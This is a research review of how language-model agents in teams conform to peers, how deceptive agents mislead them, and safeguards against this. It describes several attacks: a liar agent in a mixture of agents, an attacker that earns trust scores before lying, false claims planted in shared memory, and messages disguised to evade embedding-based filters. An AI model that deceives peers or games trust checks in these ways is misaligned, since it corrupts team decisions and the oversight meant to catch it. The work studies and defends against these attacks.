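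More capable peers were more misleading. When three peers argued for a wrong answer, the representative, Qwen2.5 7B, scored 75.0% across all the BBQ questions if the peers were also Qwen2.5 7B and 69.7% if they were Qwen2.5 14B. Ko and colleagues call this "perceived expertise", but the representative saw only the text of the arguments, so better arguments may fully explain the drop.

Models may also be easier to persuade with text like their own. Gemma3 12B scored 76.3% against wrong peers running on the same model, but 85.6% against wrong peers running on GPT-4o, which is generally more capable. This resembles the effect of group labels, except that the prompt didn't show which model had written what.

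Ko and colleagues also varied the length of one wrong peer's argument. On BBQ questions with clear evidence, lengthening it from one sentence to three paragraphs lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5 14B and by 3 to 4 for Qwen2.5 7B. They interpret this as deference to a dominant speaker, but a longer argument also has room for more invented evidence, which the wrong peers were allowed to include.

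### One liar among several models

In a *mixture of agents*, several models answer a question, a second layer of models reads those answers and writes new ones, and a final model, the aggregator, combines them. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a system with three models in each of the first two layers and Llama-3.1-70B as the aggregator. The system scored 49.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a language model acting as judge prefers a system's responses to those of an older GPT-4 model. When they told one agent to mislead the others, the score fell to 37.9%, which erased the benefit of combining several models. The score measures the general quality of the responses, not only their truth.

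Wolf and colleagues found a much larger drop on questions about long passages that the aggregator could not see. With Mixtral-8x22B as the aggregator, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3% when a single agent lied. This means something different from Asch's result, because an aggregator without the passage has no evidence of its own to defend. It has to rely on its peers, like the car whose camera is behind a van, but here there are several peers and they contradict each other.

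Wolf and colleagues also compared two kinds of misleading agent. One received a wrong answer presented as correct and argued for it, much like an honest but mistaken peer. The other also argued against the right answer and could make up evidence. The second kind did more damage with every aggregator they tested. The Llama-3.1 aggregators with 70 and 405 billion parameters were more robust than the one with 8 billion, but differed little from each other.

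A wrong majority can also form without anyone trying to deceive. In Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, ten agents judged a false news story over five rounds. Seven relied on popular, official-looking sources that carried the story, while three did slower checks that pointed to a less visible correction. A summary agent then decided whether the story was true, and it was wrong in six of ten runs.

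With only ten runs, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The seven agents also cited sources that seemed more authoritative, so the experiment can't show whether their number or their sources misled the summary agent.

Huang and colleagues separated these influences better in a debate about a faulty phone, with a moderator who initially preferred one of two remedies. The moderator abandoned the right remedy in all four runs where seven of ten agents backed the wrong one, and abandoned the wrong remedy in three of the four runs where seven backed the right one. The sample is tiny, but the moderator usually followed the majority whether it was right or wrong.

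In a third experiment, five agents passed a medical case along a chain. The second recommended the treatment that clinical guidelines supported, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended another. With the original prompts, the last two agents chose the right treatment in all ten runs. When their prompts stressed the doctor's experience, they chose the wrong one in all ten, even though the prompts also warned that authorities can be mistaken.

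### Tests on newer models

None of the models named so far is among the strongest of late 2026. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested conformed to their peers. Conformity was strong when the peers' answer was close to the model's own and negligible when it was far away. Ten peers were no more persuasive than five, and often less so. The paper suggests that several small, plausible steps could therefore move a model further than one large group pushing for a distant answer.

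A model that gives in may change only its answer, or it may also lose track of why it held the original one. *Silent Dissent* (2026) looked for internal signs of the original premise in four models. Among Qwen3.5-4B agents, 8% gave in to the majority, compared with 25% for a Gemma model, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for a Llama model. In Qwen3.5-4B, the internal signal of the original premise was 1.35 times as strong in agents that gave in as in agents whose peers had agreed with them. In the Llama model, it was 0.06 times as strong.

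That comparison is rough because the two sets of agents answered different questions. In Llama and Qwen3.6-27B, mentioning another premise weakened the signal about as much as giving in did, even when the agent kept its answer. A weak signal therefore doesn't prove that the model has abandoned its original view.

### Why models give way

One possible explanation is that models learn to defer when developers train them on human ratings. These ratings tend to reward agreement with the user, and a habit of agreeing could extend to peers. Soffer and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause. A general habit of agreeing would not make a model follow Group Green less than an unlabelled group, and training to please people should make human majorities the most persuasive. They think it more likely that models picked up the pattern from text in which people trust insiders and distrust outsiders.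 All their models had been trained on human ratings, so the experiment can't settle the matter. Testing the same models before and after that training would help.

Another explanation is that switching to the peers' answer is often reasonable. Suppose each peer is right 60% of the time on questions with four options, and its errors are spread evenly over the other three. A peer is then 0.6 / 0.133 = 4.5 times as likely to answer C when C is right as when B is right. If seven independent peers all answer C, their answers favour C over B by 4.5⁷, or about 37,000 to 1. Even a model that gave B a 99% probability should then switch to C.

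If the seven peers are copies of one model and always make the same mistakes, their seven answers count as one. The evidence for C is then only 4.5 to 1, and the model should keep its answer. The prompts in these experiments don't specify which of these cases applies, so a conformity rate of 13.3% could be too high or too low.

Some results fit this explanation well. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, models conformed most on the tasks that other models found hardest, where a model has good reason to doubt itself. Reasoning first halved conformity, perhaps partly because it also helped the models solve more of the questions alone.

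The effect of the group labels is harder to justify. A correct ally from another group should make models less likely to choose the wrong answer, yet it made them choose it more often. Models would do this if they treated an outsider's answer as evidence against that answer, but the prompts gave them no reason to.

The wording of the prompt may explain much of the rest. Ko and colleagues told the representative to choose the correct answer "based on the responses generated by other agents" and, in some versions of the prompt, to synthesise the input of all the agents. A model that reports the majority view is arguably following these instructions. When Ko and colleagues asked Qwen2.5 14B to explain one of its wrong decisions, it cited "the majority of the responses". Gemma3 12B's fall to 8.4% with five wrong peers may also reflect how it interpreted the task more than which answer it judged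 correct.

A better experiment would vary the instructions separately from the evidence. Researchers would ask the model for its own judgement in some prompts and for a summary of the group's view in others. They would also tell it how accurate its peers had been and whether those peers had worked independently. From that information, they could calculate how far the model should follow its peers and compare the result with how far it does.

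## Tests of safeguards for teams of language models

In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) found that small models hardly used the information they were given about their peers' past accuracy, which could have helped them give each peer's answer a suitable weight.

### Judging peers by their record

In these tests, a model saw two peers' answers to five earlier questions, then a new question and the peers' answers to it. One peer was always right and the other was always wrong. The researchers trained the models with rewards for correct final answers. On Math500, a set of math problems, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 64.9% without peers, 73.0% when it saw the peers' answers, and 86.5% when it also saw their reasoning.

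To test whether the model was using the peers' records, the researchers swapped the peers' roles on the new question, so that the peer with the better record now gave a wrong answer. If the model trusted that record, its accuracy should have collapsed. It fell only to 62.2% when the peers gave answers and 81.1% when they gave reasoning, so the model had mostly judged the answers in front of it.

In a second test, both peers answered the new question wrongly. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to 5.4% with answers only, and from 86.5% to 48.7% with reasoning. The model could have solved many of these problems alone, but it had learned to rely on its peers, which was sensible during training because one of the two was always right. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 37 test questions, but a drop to two correct answers is still far too large to be chance.

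Epistemic Context Learning splits the decision into two stages. In the first, the model sees only the peers' history and summarizes how reliable each peer has been, so a persuasive new answer can't affect this summary. In the second, it sees the summary, the new question and the current answers, but not the history. In one version, the model also names the most reliable peer at the end of the first stage, and training rewards it for naming the right one. This raised accuracy on Math500 to 81.1% with answers only and 100% with reasoning. Adding the same reward without separating the stages lowered accuracy from 73.0% to 62.2%, because the model learned to guess the reliable peer from the current answers.

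The history doesn't show which old answers were correct, so the model has to work that out itself. This is a serious limitation on hard questions. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen3-8B identified the best of four peers only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It answered 75% of the questions correctly when it picked the best peer and 33% when it didn't.

The researchers also tested larger models, without extra training. The table shows their accuracy on 90 general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro. One of four peers gave the right answer and the other three gave plausible wrong ones. In the last column, the peer with the best record gave a wrong answer and a previously unreliable peer gave the right one.

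| Model | Alone | With peers, no history | Two-stage method | Two-stage method, trusted peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (trained) | 70.0% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 87.8% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 80.0% | 84.4% | 87.8% | 78.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.6% | 84.4% | 97.8% | 66.7% |

The drop in the last column confirms that the models now use the peers' records, but doing so can greatly reduce their accuracy. On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.0% alone and 35.0% after its trusted peer started answering incorrectly. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a peer with a good record may later fail or come under an attacker's control. The method also gave smaller and less consistent gains when all the peers were trying to answer correctly.

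### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, tested an attacker that earns trust before it lies. They used the *Friedkin–Johnsen model*, which sociologists developed to describe how people in a group change their opinions. An agent's belief in the next round is

γ × its initial belief + (1 − γ) × [α × its current belief + (1 − α) × its peers' average belief],

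where the average gives more weight to peers the agent trusts more. The number γ measures how firmly the agent holds on to its initial belief, and α measures how slowly it changes its current one. With γ = 0, the formula becomes the linear consensus rule, under which one stubborn agent eventually wins over everyone else.

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.2 and α = 0.5 initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, and its only neighbour is a stubborn attacker that always gives that answer 0. The agent's belief falls to 0.54, then 0.40 and 0.34, and settles at 0.30. Its initial evidence still has some influence, but too little for the agent to choose the right answer.

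The attacker's position in the network also matters. With the same invented values of γ and α, six agents and equal trust in every neighbour, the attacker's opinion contributes 72% of the team's final average if the attacker is the hub that relays all messages, 40% if all the agents can talk to each other, and 29% if the attacker talks only to an honest hub. Abedini and colleagues tested these three arrangements in real teams of six language models, using questions the teams answered correctly without an attacker. The attacker turned correct agents wrong 65%, 33% and 24% of the time, respectively. These rates measure something different from the formula's shares, but the order is the same.

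The models reported their beliefs as probabilities over ten rounds, and the fitted formula explained between 85% and 98% of the variation. When the researchers fitted it to the earlier rounds, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. This second result is weaker evidence than it appears, because beliefs usually settle within ten rounds, which makes the last few easy to predict. The formula also has no term for the quality of an argument, so it can describe how far an agent moves towards its peers but can't be used to judge whether the agent should move.

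### An attacker that earns trust first

Judging by the formula, an attacker can be limited by making honest agents more stubborn, adding more of them, or reducing their trust in the attacker. Stubbornness also stops agents from accepting corrections, and extra agents cost money, so Abedini and colleagues concentrated on trust. The system's owner tests every agent on ten questions with known answers and squares the agent's accuracy to get a trust score, so an agent with 80% accuracy gets 0.64. Each message then carries the sender's score, and the prompt instructs agents to follow the most trusted peers instead of the majority.

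The table shows how often the attacker got agents to switch from correct answers to wrong ones, averaged over the three kinds of network. In the last two columns, the attacker answered the ten test questions correctly before it started to lie.

| Model | No trust scores | Fixed scores | Fixed scores, attacker earns trust first | Updated scores, attacker earns trust first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
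| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Fixed trust scores worked well against an attacker that lied from the start. They did much worse than no scores against an attacker that waited before lying, because agents were told to follow whoever scored highest. Updating the scores on a random fifth of later questions removed most of this harm, but three of the five models still did worse than without trust scores.

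Ten questions are also too few to measure reliability well. An honest agent that is right 80% of the time has about a one in eight chance of getting six or fewer right and scoring 0.36 or less, and about a one in nine chance of getting all ten right and scoring the maximum of 1.

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, propose trust scores in which old evidence fades and failures count more than successes. If failures count three times as much, an agent that passes 90% of its checks settles at a score of 0.75, and one that passes 30% at about 0.13. Their system uses the scores to grant and withdraw permissions, such as access to a tool. A low score for factual reliability blocks risky actions however cooperative the agent seems. They tested the system only in a numerical simulation, which assumes that it can check each agent's reliability as the agent works.

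### Judging the answer instead of the sender

In *Self-Anchored Consensus*, agents ignore their peers' records and judge each answer themselves. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapted it from W-MSR, the filter that discards extreme values. Again, the designer chooses F, the number of unreliable neighbours to tolerate. Each agent answers the question and gives its own answer a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. In every round, it then does the following:

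1. It exchanges answers with its neighbours and scores theirs in the same way.
2. Of the answers that score lower than its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
3. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, writes a new answer and scores that.

The network must be (F + 1)-robust, a weaker condition than the (2F + 1)-robustness that W-MSR requires. This leaves every agent at least one answer to read after filtering and prevents filtering from splitting the team into isolated groups. A reliable agent keeps only answers that it scores at least as high as the worst answer from a reliable agent. The guarantee depends on the agent's own scores, so an agent that can't recognise a wrong answer gets little protection.

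Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that gives more weight to peers reporting high confidence. Each team had seven agents that could all communicate with each other. In the first two rows, four agents ran on a stronger model, two ran on a weaker one, and the seventh was a liar that always claimed complete confidence. In the last row, each team had four strong agents and three liars. The figures are accuracy before and after six rounds of discussion.

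| Problems and stronger model | Strong agents, CP-WBFT | Strong agents, Self-Anchored Consensus | Weak agents, Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, GPT-4o mini | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% | 26% → 34% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% | 42% → 55% |
| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% | – |

The method clearly prevents the collapse that false confidence causes, and weak agents learned something from strong ones. But the strong agents gained little from the discussion, and in the last test they would have done better without it. The seven agents also needed 91 model calls per question instead of seven.

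The lying agents in these tests were easy to defend against. They repeated a weak model's wrong answers and falsely claimed to be confident. Self-Anchored Consensus does not use those claims, so a lying agent of this kind is no more dangerous than an honest agent that is bad at mathematics. An agent that argued convincingly for a wrong answer would test the method much better. Lee and colleagues also point out that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores, discard them and never recover from its mistake.

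*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) applies the classical filters to language models that have to agree on a single integer. The filters restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other, and they helped in sparser networks that met the robustness condition. Agreeing on a plan or a written answer is harder, because there is no obvious highest or lowest value to discard.

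### Filters that look for unusual messages

Other safeguards look for messages that differ from the rest. They convert each message into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar numbers. G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN combine the embeddings with information about who talks to whom, then remove whatever looks unusual. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) explain why such filters accept false messages that resemble true ones.

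Suppose a filter gives every honest message a score of at least 2 and rejects scores below 0, and the score changes by at most 4 per unit of distance between embeddings. Any message within half a unit of an honest one will then pass, even if it is false. Training against crude attacks can make this worse, because crude false messages differ so much from honest ones that the filter can separate them without learning a precise boundary. This leaves a wide area where better-disguised messages pass.

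Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of disguise. The attacker changed its position gradually, surrounded a short false instruction with accurate text, or encouraged honest agents to disagree so that its own messages stood out less. The table shows how accurately teams running on Llama-3.1-8B answered general-knowledge questions.

| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | GUARDIAN | Token confidence |
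|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 68.0% | 67.0% | 68.0% |
| Crude attack | 21.4% | 42.4% | 34.2% | 62.4% |
| Gradual change | 36.6% | 43.4% | 32.6% | 62.8% |
| Mostly accurate text | 39.6% | 30.2% | 30.2% | 48.6% |
| Encouraged disagreement | 40.2% | 44.2% | 35.0% | 46.8% |

Both embedding-based filters performed worse than no defence when the attacker sent mostly accurate messages. These messages were an average distance of 0.156 from honest ones, while honest messages that supported different answers were 0.162 apart. A filter strict enough to catch this attacker would therefore probably block honest dissent too.

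The defence in the last column uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each token as it writes. The system measures the uncertainty of a message's least certain tokens, then either blocks uncertain messages or labels them with a confidence score. Unlike the self-reported confidence in CP-WBFT, this score comes from the model's internal calculations, so an agent can't raise it just by claiming to be sure. But an outsider that runs its own model could send false probabilities. The method also favours confident wrong answers over hesitant correct ones.

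Both kinds of filter must act early. Without blocking, honest agents began to repeat the attacker's claims, which made the source harder to identify. Token confidence's ability to identify the attacker fell from 0.83 in the first round to 0.55 in the third, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. False claims also spread faster in denser networks. The attack succeeded in 48% of cases when all the agents could communicate with each other, but in only 16% when each possible link had a 10% chance of existing. Extra links, which the robustness conditions require, therefore help only if agents filter messages effectively before passing them on.

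### Evidence that only one agent has

A team can also fail when nobody lies and the evidence it needs is available. In a *hidden-profile* task, the evidence shared by all agents suggests a wrong answer, and the team can find the right one only by combining facts that individual agents hold. Suppose several agents are diagnosing a patient with chest pain. All of them have read a chart that suggests a heart attack, and three also have one further test result each. Together, these results show that the cause is a tear in the aorta. If every message mentions the chart and concludes "heart attack", the test results get little attention.

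*Neuro-Inspired Inhibitory Message Passing for Accurate and Token-Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Siboni, Springer and Rostami, 2026) describes *inhibitory message passing*, which filters the messages agents send each other. When an agent's message repeats one of its own pieces of evidence, a program forwards the original sentence once per round to each agent that doesn't have it. The program removes everything else, including the sender's reasoning and answer. It recognises evidence by matching rare words, so it needs no training or extra model calls.

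On HiddenBench, a collection of such tasks, teams of 16 agents running on seven open-weight models scored 76% to 89% with this method and 6% to 16% with ordinary messages. Accuracy also rose by about 60 percentage points for two commercial models, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Teams used 10% to 46% fewer tokens in the main comparison because they no longer had to read the same evidence repeatedly. In a team of 64, an agent was sent an average of 3,641 tokens of evidence each round, of which the program delivered 85.

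These results support the idea from social learning theory that agents should share evidence instead of conclusions. When Siboni and colleagues added the senders' reasoning and answers back to the selected evidence, accuracy fell from 88% with both main models to 44% with Qwen3-8B and 54% with Olmo-3-7B. Repetition also lowered accuracy. When the program delivered every copy of each sentence, accuracy on HiddenBench fell to between 42% and 53%, even though no sentence contained another agent's conclusion.

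This method should do best on hidden-profile tasks. For two of the three benchmarks, the researchers also kept only problems that a model could solve with all the evidence but not with the shared evidence alone. Programming teams often need each other's intermediate results, which the method would remove. The method also doesn't check whether evidence is true, so the program protects evidence held by only one agent whether it is true or false. Accuracy fell when the researchers gave one agent a false sentence.

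### Trust that a shared memory adds

Some teams save records of tasks they completed successfully and read the most relevant ones before starting a new task. Ahn and Chang (2026) found in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* that these records can make false statements more persuasive. In their tests, one of three agents helped the team solve an early task, but its messages included a false statement about a later question. The team got the early task right, so the system saved the whole record, including the false statement.

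The table shows how often the team then changed a right answer to the wrong one the attacker wanted. Basic memory saves complete records, while G-Memory is an existing system that organises and selects what it saves.

| Memory and questions | Attacker states the claim directly | Claim in memory, attacker absent | Claim in memory, attacker refers to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, MMLU-Pro | 3.6% | 22.9% | 32.5% |
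| Basic, TruthfulQA | 18.1% | 60.2% | 79.5% |
| Basic, MedMCQA | 11.9% | 49.3% | 79.1% |
| G-Memory, MMLU-Pro | 2.5% | 9.9% | 22.2% |
| G-Memory, TruthfulQA | 25.3% | 13.9% | 34.2% |
| G-Memory, MedMCQA | 10.5% | 18.4% | 39.5% |

The team's success showed that its answer to the early task was right, but not whether the extra statement was true. Ahn and Chang argue that agents nevertheless treated the statement as part of the team's successful experience. This is plausible, but repetition may explain some of the effect. The attacker could include the statement in up to three earlier tasks, and the basic memory gave all the agents three records before the discussion began. In a fairer comparison, agents would see the same text the same number of times, with only its description changed.

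The attack was least effective on MMLU-Pro, where agents could often work out the answer themselves. G-Memory helped partly because it retrieved the false records less often. Adding an agent to audit the team gave only partial protection. The attacker had an unusual advantage because it knew in advance which question the team would face.

A safer memory would record who made each statement and whether anyone had checked it. Agents could then treat an unchecked statement as one peer's claim, even if the task it first appeared in was successful.

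### How the safeguards compare

These tests used different tasks, models and attackers, so we can't tell from their results which safeguard is best. The safeguards do differ clearly in the resources they need, the assumptions they depend on and how they treat a correct minority.

| Safeguard | Cost | Main assumption | When a correct minority gets a hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Context Learning | One extra model call per decision, and sometimes training | Peers with good records stay reliable | If it has the best record |
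| Trust scores from test questions | Questions with known answers and a trusted operator | Peers behave the same way outside the tests | If it has high scores |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | About 13 times as many model calls with six rounds | Agents can recognise a correct answer | If others can check its answer |
| Embedding-based filters | Little computation, but usually training data | False messages look unusual | If its messages look ordinary |
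| Token confidence | Little, if the system can read token probabilities | Models are less certain when they write false messages | If it is confident |
| Inhibitory message passing | Negative, since it saves tokens | Evidence is true and has a known source | Nearly always, but so does a lone liar |

Inhibitory message passing is the only one of these safeguards designed to protect a fact that a single agent knows, and the only one that does not try to judge reliability. Combining it with trust scores would make sense, because agents would then receive each piece of evidence with its source's record but without its source's conclusion. Siboni and colleagues suggest learning which sources are reliable as a next step, but they have not tested it. Even this combination could not distinguish an honest source from a dishonest one with an equally good record. Before making an important decision,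 the receiving agent should repeat any search or tool call that produced the evidence.

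## Experiments with gated and layer-wise fusion of hidden states

A hidden state is an array of numbers that takes effect inside the receiving model before that model writes anything. People can't read it, and agents can't repeat the search or calculation behind it, as they can with a text message. Safeguards therefore have to limit where the numbers can enter, compare them with what the receiver expected, or check who sent them.

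### How one model's hidden state enters another

To produce the next token, each layer of a language model compares the current token with all the keys in its KV cache and averages the corresponding values, giving the most weight to the closest matches. This lookup is called attention.

The simplest way to share a hidden state is to join two caches end to end. LatentMAS, by Zou and colleagues, does this between copies of one model. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) explain in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* that it places the sender's cache in front of the receiver's at every layer. The receiver then continues as if it had processed the sender's text itself. There is no gate, so attention alone determines how much each of the sender's tokens counts. Attention depends on how well a key matches the current token, and a false statement about the right subject can match as well as a true one.

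Joining caches works only if the two models store their keys and values in the same format. Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, connect different models by training a small network, the *fuser*, between them. For each text, it works as follows:

1. Both models process the same text. The fuser pairs their tokens and then their layers, starting with the last layer of each model and working backwards.
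2. At each pair of layers, a projection combines the sender's keys and values with the receiver's and converts the result to the receiver's format.
3. A weighting step scales this result. The weights depend on the text, so they can differ from one message to the next.
4. A gate for that layer either admits the scaled result or blocks it.

In simplified form, the receiver's new cache at a layer is

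its own cache + g × w × m,

where m is the projected mixture, w is the weight and g is the gate. The fuser adds to the receiver's cache and does not overwrite it, which turned out to be essential. On four multiple-choice tests, replacing the receiver's cache with the projected one gave an average accuracy of 20.7%, worse than guessing. Adding the mixture to the receiver's own cache raised this to 44.9%, and the gates raised it to about 48%.

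During training, a gate can take any value between 0 and 1, so training can adjust it gradually. A setting called the temperature falls from 1 to 0.001, which pushes the gate's value toward 0 or 1. Ignoring random noise, a gate with an internal score of 0.5 has a value of about 0.62 at the start and practically 1 at the end. After training, the gate value g is either 0 or 1 at each layer and stays the same for every message.

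With a sender of 0.5 billion parameters and a receiver of 0.6 billion, Cache-to-Cache answered 42.9% of general-knowledge questions correctly. The receiver scored 35.5% alone and 41.0% with text messages. Cache-to-Cache was also faster, taking 0.40 seconds per question compared with 1.52 for text messages, because the sender didn't have to write anything. The comparison with text is not quite fair, though, because the sender was prompted to describe the background knowledge in one sentence and not to give an answer, a restriction that didn't apply to the cache.

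### What a trained gate can and cannot block

Fu and colleagues trained the fuser to help the receiver predict the next token of a good response, using ordinary text and cooperative senders. After training on general data, over 98% of the gates were open, so the fuser selected information mostly through the weights, which averaged less than 0.1 in some layers. After training on exam questions alone, about 53% of the gates were open, and most of the open layers had average weights above 0.4.

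These gates therefore reflect which layers were useful on average during training. They limit which layers any peer can influence, but they don't close when a particular message is false. The weights do respond to the message, and training may have tuned them to discount a visibly confused sender, since that would help with honest mistakes, but training included no examples of deliberate deception.

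Fusion does pass on honest mistakes. Fu and colleagues give an example in which the receiver, working alone, correctly answered an accounting question with $2,500. After fusion with a sender whose answer was $3,700, it answered $3,700. Text from the sender misled it in the same way. The receiver's correct answer had been partly luck, since its working gave $2,400 and it chose the nearest option. It therefore had little evidence of its own to set against the sender's.

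Closing some layers to peer messages could keep a false one from changing the receiver's answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the receiver's local evidence favours the right answer over a wrong one by 2.0 *logits* (units of log odds), which means odds of about 7.4 to 1, or a probability of 88%. A false message shifts the balance towards the wrong answer by 0.4 logits at each layer open to it. With eight open layers, the total shift is 3.2 logits, so the receiver favours the wrong answer. With three, the shift is 1.2 logits, and the receiver still favours the right answer.

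The last column of the table shows the reverse case, in which the receiver's own evidence favours the wrong answer by 2.0 logits and an honest peer favours the right one by the same amount.

| Open layers | Probability of the right answer, false message | Probability of the right answer, honest correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 23% | 77% |

Each closed layer makes the receiver harder to mislead and harder to correct by the same amount. The number of open layers therefore only determines where the receiver falls on the trade-off between Resistance and Receptivity.

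A gate can improve both columns only if it treats true and false messages differently. Suppose all eight layers stay open, but a separate check cuts the weight of suspicious messages to a quarter. If the check is right, the false message pushes by only 0.8 logits, and the receiver has a 77% chance of the right answer whether it gets the false message or the honest correction. If the check wrongly flags the correction as suspicious, that chance falls to 23%.

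In a real network, the effects of different layers don't simply add up, because what one layer admits changes the input to every later layer, and those layers can amplify or cancel it. Attention weights must also sum to one, so giving more weight to one input leaves less for the others.

Fu and colleagues gave a model worked examples before a question, then deleted the examples from its cache and kept only the part for the question, which the examples had influenced. Using this enriched cache at all 28 layers raised accuracy from 58.4% to 62.3%. Using it at one layer at a time lowered accuracy at 26 of the 28 layers and barely raised it at the other two. If these single-layer effects simply added up, enriching every layer would have lowered accuracy by about 57 percentage points instead of raising it by about 4.

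Fusing less is not automatically safer either. In another test, Fu and colleagues fused the cache for only some of the tokens. Accuracy first fell as the fused share grew, and rose steadily only after it passed half. The fuser had been trained on complete caches, so partial ones were unfamiliar input. Closing layers after training could cause the same problem.

### Whether the channel carries information

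Before testing a safeguard, researchers need to know that hidden states carry information from one agent to another, because a receiver will appear to resist a false message that never reached it. Better benchmark scores don't prove that information gets through, since the receiver could benefit from the extra computation or from having any well-formed cache in front of its own.

Cheng and colleagues tested this by replacing the receiver's cache. In one version, the receiver got the cache from a different question. In others, it got zeros or random numbers with the same average and spread as the real cache.

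They first used questions that the receiver could not answer alone. The sender was given four invented facts, each pairing a made-up name with a made-up word, and the receiver had to identify the name linked to a given word. The table shows how often a Qwen3-8B receiver answered correctly with each of three systems. KVComm, by Shi and colleagues, passes on only selected layers, here 11 of 36.

| System | Correct cache | Cache from another question | Cache with irrelevant facts |
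|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11% | 24% |
| KVComm | 32% | 23% | 24% |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 23% | 21% |

LatentMAS clearly delivers the facts, but the receiver also usually followed a wrong message. When it was given the cache from another question, about 64% of its answers matched the answer to that question, which is why it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. It had no evidence of its own and only one peer, so it could not check the message.

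Cheng and colleagues tested the released Cache-to-Cache fuser for one pair of models and found no sign that it passed on the sender's private facts. This is surprising given Cache-to-Cache's benchmark gains, though they don't conclude that the gains are false. Both models read the same text during training, so the fuser never had to convey a fact that only the sender knew, which may explain how both findings can be true.

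In a control experiment by Fu and colleagues, most of the improvement also didn't depend on another model's knowledge. The average gain on the four tests was about 9.5 percentage points when the sender was a second copy of the receiver, compared with 11.0 when it was a different model. A much stronger sender did seem to contribute some knowledge. With a 4-billion-parameter sender and a more complex fuser, the small receiver's score on general-knowledge questions rose from 36% to 63%.

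Cheng and colleagues then ran LatentMAS on standard benchmarks, where the receiver could work out the answer itself. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93.7% with the correct cache and 93.7% with one from another problem. On medical exam questions, the scores were 75.2% and 74.8%, but replacing the cache with zeros lowered the score by 14.7 points. So the receiver used the cache, but which question it came from hardly mattered. For all seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark, the difference between the correct and mismatched caches was reliably smaller than the 2.8-point gain over text reported for LatentMAS. In one of the seven, the correct cache had an advantage of 1.5 points.

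In a concurrent audit summarised by Cheng and colleagues, Zhang and Emu also replaced LatentMAS messages with those from other examples. They likewise concluded that overall accuracy doesn't reveal what a hidden message contributes. They ran fewer repetitions, so they could not establish that the remaining differences were below one percentage point.

These audits matter for safety tests because almost any safeguard would look good on a benchmark like GSM8K, where the receiver does no worse with the wrong cache and a gate therefore has no harm to prevent. The made-up facts are a much better starting point, but a test of conflicting evidence would also have to give the receiver facts of its own.

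Of these experiments, KVComm's comes closest to testing the effect of limiting layers. Sending 11 layers raised its accuracy by about 8 points over a cache of irrelevant facts, compared with 76 points for LatentMAS. Sending fewer layers may therefore greatly reduce what a peer can convey, but that also means less true information. The comparison is rough because the two systems differ in more than the number of layers.

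### Gates that judge each message

Other gates are designed to select which messages to fuse. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes Herald, a module added to each agent in a team that has already learned to cooperate. The agents are units in the game StarCraft, not language models. At every step, each agent broadcasts its last action and a compact hidden state of 32 variables.

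Herald keeps a running summary of the team's activity and uses it to predict each teammate's next message. It then compares the message with the prediction, allowing for how certain the prediction was. In an invented example, a teammate has six possible actions, and Herald gives one of them a probability of 90% and the others 2% each. A message reporting one of the unlikely actions has a surprise of −ln(0.02), or 3.9, while the average surprise for that prediction is 0.5. If Herald had considered all six actions equally likely, any report would have a surprise of 1.8, exactly the average, and would give no grounds for suspicion. Like the statistical distance gate, Herald compares a gap with its expected size, but it learns what to expect.

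A trained classifier turns these figures into a first trust score for each message. Herald then adjusts the score using the other messages that arrived at the same step, giving more weight to those that scored well. If the result is below a threshold, Herald discards the message and substitutes its own prediction. It also lowers the agent's attention to a doubtful prediction, much as LUCIA does with suspicious features from vehicles.

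The substitution makes the problem of the honest outlier worse. If Herald rejects a true but unexpected report, the agent instead receives the message it expected. The other teammates' messages may prevent this, but only if they also reflect the unexpected event.

Most of the tests of Herald concerned lost messages. With 90% of messages lost, teams using Herald kept on average 92.1% of the win rate they had with perfect communication. In the "corridor" scenario, the win rate was 57.9% with perfect communication, 52.5% with Herald and 13.5% when agents ignored the missing messages.

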